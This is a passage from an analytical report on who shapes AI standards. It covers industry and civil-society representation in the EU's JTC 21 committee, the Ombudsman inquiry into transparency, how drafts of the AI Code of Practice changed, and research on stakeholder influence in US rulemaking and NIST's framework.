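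The grants total about €4.2 million a year. The largest goes to SBS, which represents businesses, so the money funds more than civil society. SBS also chairs the working group that writes the central drafts, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so no big technology company chairs those meetings. Small firms may well agree with the union that a standard should not suit only multinationals, but disagree with it about the cost of a six-week test.

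ETUC has the smallest grant and perhaps the widest task. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' views while taking part in the meetings is a full-time job. ECOS seems to ask for the papers of committees it has no time to sit on, as the Australian consumer federation did in the 1980s.

The Commission evaluated the whole system in June 2025 and found that EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they struggle with the length of the process, the standards bodies' governance, and a shortage of people who understand standards. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents, in a committee where some members have twenty years' experience and know the rules by heart.

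Civil society groups without a grant of this kind also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit. The Commission has funded some outside experts from civil society, universities and small firms through separate grants. It says JTC 21 has far more experts in law and fundamental rights than committees for other product laws. Their expertise is more relevant there. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights. A committee on toys, for example, deals with flammability and banned chemicals and doesn't have to decide when a ranking of job applicants becomes discriminatory.

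The Annex III organisations are at a further disadvantage because they have no automatic right to attend the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. JTC 21 can adopt or borrow from ISO/IEC standards, and in its 2024 progress table it rated more than a third of its projects as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Company employees edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor. By the time the union's expert sees a draft in JTC 21, part of the argument may already have taken place at meetings she could not attend. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that consumer and worker groups would need twice the resources to cover both the European and international committees.

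### Skipping the last vote

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. On 30 September, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work told JTC 21 not to start any new projects outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were over. In mid-October the boards also adopted exceptional measures meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

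Under one measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts before the full working groups saw them "for information and final comments". The other measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the formal vote.

The second measure changes what happens to comments, although the trade unions' European organisation never had a vote to lose. For example, the union might get its national body to support the draft on risk management and attach a comment asking for tests on applicants with career breaks. If the enquiry is positive and the boards skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comment in the next version of the standard. In the meantime, the Commission can cite the current version, and every company that follows it will be presumed to comply.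 A national body can still press for the change by voting against the draft, but if it supports most of a long-awaited standard, it may not want to block it over one clause.

According to ETUC, some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected to the decisions, and the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan, drawn up with the heads of the groups and projects, to take account of their concerns. CEN-CENELEC defends the package as temporary. It says it consulted the Annex III organisations beforehand, the working groups can still comment, and the enquiry remains open to everyone.

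The defence is fair for the enquiry, but the small drafting group is harder to judge. Picking people who are already active makes sense if the aim is speed, but it favours those whose employers can spare them. Using a small group may also have changed less than it appears to. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

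### Two counts that disagree

Nobody outside JTC 21 has a list of its members with their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to make one by searching LinkedIn and other public pages, and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members.

| Group | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
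| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. More than half worked for European companies, most of which had only one representative.

The European Commission replied in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and that this was reasonable for technical standards. It also said that more than 200 experts were registered, so the campaign group had found at most about 70% of them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at more than 300.

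In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. If so, industry was in the minority a few months after the Commission had called it the majority.

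Both counts could be accurate if they treat consultants differently. On Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, even if all 29 "others" were public officials or independents, adding them to the 36 people from academia and civil society would give only 65 of 143 people (45%) from outside companies and consultancies. But if the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, they would bring the 36 to 60, and only 12 of the "others" would be needed to reach a majority of 72. With all 29, the total would be 89, or 62%.

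This explanation is possible but not established. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, and the Commission's account of them includes neither the number of replies nor a definition of "independent". The membership may also have changed, or members from outside industry may have been more eager to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The LinkedIn count may be biased too, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a much better reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 than a civil servant has, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

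The disagreement is therefore largely about how to class consultants, and no single label fits them well because a consultant may work for a hospital one month and a cloud provider the next. Meeting participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to say who is paying them. The Commission can't tell who is paying them either, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

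### Who sits on the national committees

Since the national bodies hold the votes, the make-up of their mirror committees may matter more than the number of experts in JTC 21. A few of these committees publish their membership lists, and Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three. Industry held more than half of the places on the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. The British committee, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, had 2 members from civil society out of 89. The Dutch committee had 30 members from industry out of 52, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

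The three committees are in countries that are large or unusually open, and they are not a representative sample of Europe. But their membership data are consistent with one another and come from the standards bodies' own lists instead of LinkedIn profiles. The data also suggest why a union might do well in a working group and badly in a vote. Two people with good arguments can hold up a consensus of thirty experts, but they are much easier to overlook in a mirror committee of 89 that must settle on one national position.

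No rule requires a mirror committee to have such a membership. The Commission has repeatedly urged national authorities to join, and the fee cannot be the only thing keeping unions out. A national union federation with a few specialists in digital policy has to decide whether to send one of them to a committee for several years, and may reasonably think that person would achieve more by lobbying ministers.

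### What insiders describe

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. Some described companies with many seats. One long-serving expert had seen people from seven countries make much the same point, in what appeared to be a consensus, and then realised that they all had the same line manager. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. Others believed that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

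Kris Shrishak, a long-time participant from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, described a less visible advantage. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as bias testing can submit it on the first day, and everyone else then argues about that text. The closer the final standard is to the policy, the less the company has to change. A company's practices can thus become the rule, as Edelman and colleagues found in American employment law.

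One anonymous expert thought that the real influence lies in how delegates phrase things. The expert said a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or ask for clarification at just the right moment. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the agreed national position, but a person who prepares the meetings and knows the files will usually influence what that position is. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted the plenary meeting in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission answered that the host changes each time, that the national body chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

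The civil society members, however, told Corporate Europe Observatory that they are very active in the working groups and do improve the protection of fundamental rights. Hallensleben confirmed that large companies usually have more resources and that many participants prefer descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements, but he did not say that they get what they want.

A campaign group chose these interviewees and what to print from them, and it was about to file a complaint on the same subject. A dozen insiders can show that something happens in JTC 21, but not how often. One account of seven colleagues raising their hands together shows that a company can do this. Finding out whether it is routine would require the minutes of many meetings, with employers' names in them.

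Interviews are even weaker evidence of motives. The committee spent more than a year arguing over whether to base its quality management standard on ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission later judged unsuitable. Some interviewees suspected that big technology companies deliberately prolonged the dispute to keep the work at the international level, but a company that sincerely preferred a single global standard would have behaved the same way.

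Seat counts are also a poor measure of influence, because they give the same weight to a member who never attends and to the one who writes the first draft. Fifty-four company experts may disagree with each other. For example, a medical device maker that buys AI models wants far more information about them than the seller wants to disclose. If the union's clause on career breaks fails, its expert may blame the number of company experts, even if the clause failed because she never answered their question about where the test data would come from. To learn who had influence, a researcher would have to compare what each side proposed with what the drafters wrote.

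### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's members and requested the minutes of the working group on operational aspects. On 16 July it took its findings to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

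The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case involving the building firm James Elliott Construction, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In 2024, in a case brought by the transparency group Public.Resource.Org, it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, the people who write them should work in the open, as legislators do. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

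In January 2025 the European Commission wrote that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they write it. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was sceptical at first. In the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law and asked 13 questions.

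The Commission was more careful in its reply of February 2026. It acknowledged that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said it does not decide the technical content. It did not change its position on openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes and member lists. It also argued that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It added that outsiders can comment in the public enquiry, and that member states and Parliament can object after citation.

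It also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. That is a good reason not to ban people with a conflict of interest from the committee, but it does not apply to the request to publish whom members work for, which would exclude nobody. It is also unclear how publishing a list of employers would reduce sales of standards, although free drafts might.

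The legal argument is about timing. If public rights begin when a standard is cited, people can read the standard once it binds companies in practice, but they can't find out who proposed a clause while there is still time to oppose it. In April 2026, Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She thanked the Commission for clarifying its monitoring and inclusion efforts, but asked for a meeting about openness and the Commission's legal tools for demanding more of it.

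The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, and it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

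Both sides could claim some success. The Ombudsman found that the Commission supervised the process properly, but this does not settle whether JTC 21 was balanced. She was examining the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations outside her remit.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. It would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, add transparency requirements, and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expects open-source communities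 to benefit. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small firms' organisations support the aims but call for stronger representation of small companies.

The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. These aims conflict, as they did in October 2025. A union with one expert can read only a limited number of drafts a month, so faster drafting favours organisations with more staff, unless the duty to involve others is funded. Parliament and member state governments have yet to examine the proposal.

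### Bodies that companies or governments run

Despite its faults, JTC 21 gives outsiders a place in the working groups and holds an enquiry in which anyone can comment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models had a simpler structure, in which independent chairs drafted the text. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other stakeholders did not attend. Half a year before the chairs finished the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that this arrangement would let the companies do most of the work on it.

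The leading developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could draw on knowledge that no consumer group has and move quickly, since three companies can agree on a test sooner than some thirty national bodies can. But its founders would have an interest in the rules by which others would later judge them, a problem that Manheim and colleagues left open in their plan for an audit standards board. A company that wants a weak clause in a harmonised standard must get it past the national bodies and then the Commission. A private authority's standards would face no comparable check unless its founders or a legislature created one.

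In the United States, the White House has negotiated directly with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

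The American timetable is much shorter than the European one. JTC 21 began work in 2021 and had one standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal by the end of November 2026. The White House allowed about four months between the signing of the accord and the minimum standards, while the public enquiry on EN 18286 alone took almost three. Only the signatories have to agree to an accord, so a union that wanted auditors to look at hiring software would have to persuade the administration or one of the six companies to raise the matter. The companies are to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first contracts may have to leave open exactly what the auditors will check.

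## Whether input changes the text

To learn whether the union influenced the risk management standard, a researcher would compare the union's request with the text before and after the drafters read the request. Political scientists have often done this for American federal regulations, because US agencies normally publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. The comparison is much harder for European AI standards, whose comments and minutes are confidential.

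### Comparing comments with drafts

The researcher first records what each commenter wanted. A simple scheme records only whether the commenter wanted a stricter or looser rule. A finer one lists every request, so a letter about tests, deadlines and fees produces three entries. The researcher then codes the differences between the two versions of the rule and counts how often each group got what it asked for. It helps to have a second person code some of the same documents, because readers may disagree about whether "testing on relevant groups" meets a request for tests on applicants with career breaks.

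How often input appears to change the text depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a request. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important US regulations, found that agencies made changes in response to 42% of the issues commenters raised. They changed the text more than half the time when a comment asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. A committee could therefore truthfully report that it had accepted most of a union's comments even if it had rejected the only one the union cared about.

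An accepted request also doesn't prove influence, because the drafters may have already planned the change. Suppose they accept six of ten requests from companies and three of ten from unions, but had already planned five of the companies' changes and none of the unions'. The companies' comments then led to one change and the unions' comments led to three. A researcher would need to know what the drafters intended before they read the comments to discover this.

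Commenters may also be selective about which drafts they respond to. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, raises the possibility that groups decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win. A group that comments only when it expects to win will have a high success rate even if its comments have no effect. Counting changes to the text will also miss the success of a company that likes the draft and wants it left alone.

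Private lobbying is a bigger problem. If a developer privately persuades the drafters to leave out a test, the test never appears in a draft, so comparing drafts won't reveal the influence. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters looked for this kind of influence in 90 rules on toxic substances from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Regulated firms dominated both the informal meetings with officials and the detailed written comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people the rules were meant to protect sent only a few general comments. The firms had many chances to shape a proposal before the agency published it.

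### Business comments on American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested whether US agencies favour business when they revise their proposals. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and compared the direction commenters wanted each rule to move with the direction it moved. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, but other comments did not. The influence of business grew with its share of the comments.

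That last result is some evidence against officials having agreed with business from the start. If they had, they would have moved towards its position however many firms wrote in. But firms may write in greater numbers when they have a good case. The study also covers ordinary regulations, with roughly 50 comments each, so it provides little evidence about the rare rule that attracts national attention.

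A related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), found that attention from Congress, but not from the president, limited the influence of interest groups. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially responsive to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A union might therefore do better by writing jointly with a consumer group and an association of small firms.

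Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined a less public stage of US rulemaking, in which the president's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies can issue them. Interest groups can ask the office for a meeting during this stage. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the versions of more than 1,500 rules that entered and left the review, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* explains. Lobbying was associated with more change. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

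The software can process far more text than human readers, but it measures how much the wording changed, not whether the rule became weaker. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, had earlier found that regulated industries supplied 65% of the participants in these meetings and public interest groups 12%, and that rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change. Lobbyists presumably ask for meetings about rules they think they can change, so the meetings may not have caused the whole difference.

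Researchers could study this lobbying only because the office keeps a public record of its meetings. JTC 21 has no such record. Officials in an American agency also decide alone which comments to accept, while experts on a standards committee have to agree among themselves. The American results are a reason to expect business to have more influence in JTC 21, but they don't show how much.

### When stakeholders have to agree

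Negotiated rulemaking is the American procedure that most resembles a standards committee. An agency brings together regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, who meet in public and try to agree on a proposed rule. If they agree, the agency usually publishes their text as its proposal and invites comments as normal. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

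In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) checked both promises against every negotiated rule that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. He found only 35 among about 47,600 final rules since 1983. Agencies had announced 67 negotiations, but had abandoned 13 and were still working on 19. The completed rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement to the final text. Rules for opening drawbridges in Chicago took 179 days, and rules to protect farm workers from pesticides took almost seven years.

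These figures mean little without ordinary rules to compare them with. In 1992, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong compared the two kinds of rule at the EPA, the agency that used negotiation most. They found that negotiation saved eleven months on average, and a government review used this result to promote negotiation. But they had only four negotiated rules, and the median times for negotiated and ordinary rules were almost equal. By 1997, Coglianese could use twelve negotiated rules.

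| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, Kerwin and Furlong's four negotiated rules | 778 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time, the same four rules | 868 days | 872 days |
| Mean time, all twelve negotiated rules | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 | about a quarter |

By the dates Coglianese lists, the twelve rules took an average of 1,013 days, which still looks like a saving of three months. However, he counts from the agency's announcement of a negotiation, whereas Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal management system. The average is also sensitive to the farm worker rule, without which it would be 876 days. Coglianese concluded that negotiated rules took at least as long as ordinary ones, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998).

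The result on lawsuits was the opposite of what supporters had promised. Twelve rules are too few to prove that negotiation causes litigation, because if each rule had a one-in-four chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in eighteen by chance alone. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the claim that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits. Government Executive quotes Coglianese's explanation that the procedure "adds new sources of conflict" and raises unrealistic expectations. Members can quarrel over who gets a seat or what the committee agreed, and a group that spent two years on a compromise may be angrier when the agency changes it.

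Coglianese considered whether agencies had skewed his comparison by choosing to negotiate their most contentious rules, which people would have sued over anyway, and concluded that it was fair. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had long promoted negotiated rulemaking, disagreed with the assessment, and Coglianese answered him in 2001 in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*. Coglianese had accepted from the start that a lawsuit does not prove a process failed, but he counted lawsuits because supporters had made avoiding them a main goal.

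He also mentioned increased compliance as a possible benefit, but did not measure it. His study casts doubt on the idea that people who help write a rule will stop fighting it. It does not show whether they follow the rule more willingly, which matters more for safety culture.

### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models suits this method better than a harmonised standard does, because its drafts are public. Almost 1,000 participants joined the first plenary on 30 September 2024. They split into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical measures against those risks, and providers' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final Code followed on 10 July 2025.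 Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that the chairs' separate workshops for model providers gave those companies privileged access. They contrasted the workshops with the large online meetings, where other participants mostly typed questions into a tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The Commission had announced the workshops at the outset. It justified them by saying that providers would have to apply the Code, and promised to share minutes with the other participants.

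Minutes help, but a participant who reads in them that a company called a test impossible has missed the chance to reply while the chairs were listening. Readers can compare the drafts from before and after these workshops to see whether the text moved toward the companies' positions.

The treatment of large-scale discrimination is a good test of whether input changes the text. The first two drafts listed it among the systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the most capable class would have to assess. The third draft moved it and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which signatories could consider. Civil society groups objected, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that the chairs had made protection against these risks voluntary.

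Both sides could appeal to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights but covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could point out that far simpler software also discriminates against job applicants. Critics could reply that legislators would hardly have mentioned fundamental rights if they had wanted companies to be free to ignore them.

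The final Code is a compromise. When signatories list possible systemic risks, they must consider five types, including risks to fundamental rights, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic for their model. They must always treat four risks as systemic: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The final Code did not restore discrimination to this mandatory list.

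A coder would probably record a partial success for civil society between March and July. But the five types closely follow the Act's own definition, so the chairs' lawyers might have made the same correction without any protest. Parliamentarians also protested, which makes it impossible to credit civil society alone, especially given Yackee's finding that attention from legislators limits the influence of interest groups.

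Companies and their trade associations argued that the chairs were going beyond the Act on external evaluation, since it does not require providers to have outsiders test every model. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The third draft still included a separate commitment to obtain an independent assessment before release, unless the provider could treat the model as sufficiently safe.

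The final Code keeps the requirement for external evaluation but puts it in an appendix. Providers need not use outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. They are also excused if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and still find nobody qualified. Despite their workshops, the companies did not get rid of the requirement, and how much they gained will depend on how often they use the exceptions.

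A third provision directly concerns safety culture. The March draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final text lists not retaliating as one example of a healthy risk culture.

| Provision | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to fundamental rights | Signatories may consider them | Signatories must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |
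| External evaluation before release | Separate commitment, with exceptions | Requirement in an appendix, with exceptions |
| No retaliation against staff who report risks | Separate commitment | Example of a healthy risk culture |

The table shows one change towards civil society's position, one requirement that survived industry's objections, and one that became weaker. Staff may lose less from the weaker requirement than it appears, since EU law on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Without a record of the chairs' discussions, nobody can say whether companies asked for the weaker wording or the chairs merely wanted a shorter document.

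Industry did not see the outcome as a victory. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied to such complaints that the Code is voluntary and that providers who don't sign can show in other ways that they meet their duties. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs found the right balance, since each side had a reason to complain whatever the text contained.

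### How the Commission changed a standard

The Commission's influence on EN 18286 is the clearest case of influence on an AI standard. JTC 21 could have adopted the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the Act, as Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In October 2024 the standards bodies approved a new project for a European text.

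The European Commission later explained that it had found "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, so a risk may be anything that could upset an organisation's plans. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights.

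The companion standard on risk management is similar. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), expressly excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations". But it leaves much to the provider, who must set objective criteria for acceptable risk even though the standard specifies no acceptable levels.

JTC 21 kept some of the international material. The draft of EN 18286 defines 30 management-system terms, and 24 of the definitions come from ISO or joint ISO/IEC publications, some with changes. An annex shows how the draft's clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that supported the international standard therefore kept much of its vocabulary, but the draft uses the meaning of risk that the Commission wanted.

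The Commission also limited how much providers may decide for themselves. Smith explains that such a standard may not let them make arbitrary decisions, such as picking safeguards from a list as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's checklist for finished standards contains the same idea.

In February 2025, a dozen officials used that checklist to review all the draft standards for the Act. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission believes the review helped the experts see what was missing. The experts had good reason to listen, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. The Act also allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. When it answered the Ombudsman, the Commission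 had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

The new project is stronger evidence of influence than an accepted comment, because the Commission stated its objection before the project began and ISO/IEC 42001 shows roughly what JTC 21 might have adopted otherwise. Others also criticized the international standard, and other members may have wanted a European text too, but only the Commission could withhold the citation.

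Stakeholders' influence on the same text is much harder to see. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment alongside the national bodies. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, but it does not name a clause that they changed.

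A small difference between the draft and the adopted text shows how hard it is to tell whether a comment caused a change. The scope of the enquiry draft covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, while CEN's later description of the standard mentions maintenance but not improvement. A commenter may have wanted to spare small firms a duty to keep improving, or an editor may have thought the word unnecessary. The comments would probably show which explanation is right, but they are confidential.

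The draft gave people outside the company a role. An annex describes how a provider can consult interested parties about fundamental rights, and a note on verification mentions consulting affected people or civil society groups that represent them. However, the annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but creates no requirement, and the note lists only what checks "can include". A union that had asked for compulsory consultation would have found consultation in the text, but only as an option.

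EN 18286 went through a final formal vote, which CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures would have allowed it to skip. CEN records that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard appeared on 14 October. Some accounts give a later date because the Commission did not announce the citation until 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

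### Comments on the American framework

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework much more openly. Congress had told it to produce a voluntary framework, and in July 2021 it began by asking the public what the framework should contain. It published a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022, took comments on each, and held three workshops. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST counted about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It posted comments on its website, so anybody can compare them with the drafts.

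The March draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, and put fairness in the last group. By August, NIST had replaced the three groups with a single list that included fairness alongside safety and security. It had also moved the "govern" function from the end of the sequence to the beginning and described it as running through the other three. These were significant changes to the presentation, but NIST had no power to make them binding, so a company could ignore the framework whether or not it had won an argument about fairness.

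The process may have caused less conflict than the European ones partly because the text is voluntary. Stakeholders have less to lose when a drafting decision goes against them, and drafters can accommodate more people when no clause is binding. For the same reason, the number of accepted comments is a poor measure of what stakeholders achieved.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had spent eighteen months collecting views on the original text, but the White House settled some of the revision's content before any new consultation. Version 1.0 was still current at the start of 2026.

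### What the texts require of culture

Stakeholders and officials did get provisions on culture into some of these texts. Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The Code's examples of what would indicate such a culture concern what leaders communicate, whether staff can challenge decisions, what incentives staff have, and what happens when they report a problem.

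The measures around it are more concrete. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission published an interpretation of all three measures in October 2026, based on their wording, context and purpose and on practice in other safety-critical industries. Officials were still working out what signatories should prioritise fifteen months after the drafting ended, in a smaller process than the drafting, which had 1,000 participants.

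NIST's equivalent, GOVERN 4, is that an organisation's teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. It calls for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" (GOVERN 4.1), teams that document and communicate risks (GOVERN 4.2), and practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information (GOVERN 4.3).

A company could satisfy some of these provisions almost entirely with documents.

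| Provision | What a company could produce | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code: leaders explain the safety framework to staff | A message to all employees | Whether managers follow the framework when a release is late |
| Code: staff can challenge decisions about risk | A written procedure | Whether a challenge has ever changed a decision |
| Code: staff feel able to raise concerns | Results of an anonymous survey | Whether staff believed that it was anonymous |
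| Code: staff use reporting channels and the company acts on reports | A log of reports and responses | Which problems nobody reported |
| NIST GOVERN 4.1: policies and practices for a safety-first mindset | A policy and a training course | Whether anyone's priorities changed |
| NIST GOVERN 4.2: teams document and communicate risks | Risk assessments | Whether anyone acted on them |

Some provisions are easier to satisfy on paper than others. A company can write a policy in an afternoon, but it can't keep a truthful log of reports and responses unless people report problems and others deal with them. An inspector could choose five entries from the log and ask the people involved what happened. GOVERN 4.2 is among the easiest to satisfy on paper because it calls for documents. The second of the two imaginary software companies, which filed an excellent risk assessment and shipped on schedule,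 would have done well on it.

Harmonised standards are even less able to address culture. Under the Commission's checklist, they should preferably set requirements for products rather than for a company's competence or resources, and compliance should be objectively verifiable. A clause requiring managers to welcome bad news would not concern a product, and an inspector would struggle to verify it. The criteria do protect companies from arbitrary inspectors, and they work very well for products such as bicycle helmets.

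The Commission does not apply the checklist mechanically. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 had whole clauses on management responsibility, resources and competence, and the draft on risk management also has clauses on management and competence. The drafters of EN 18286 could justify theirs because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system that covers resources and the responsibilities of management and staff. The article doesn't mention culture, so a trade union that wanted a clause on it would have had to get it past the checklist without a legal requirement to cite.

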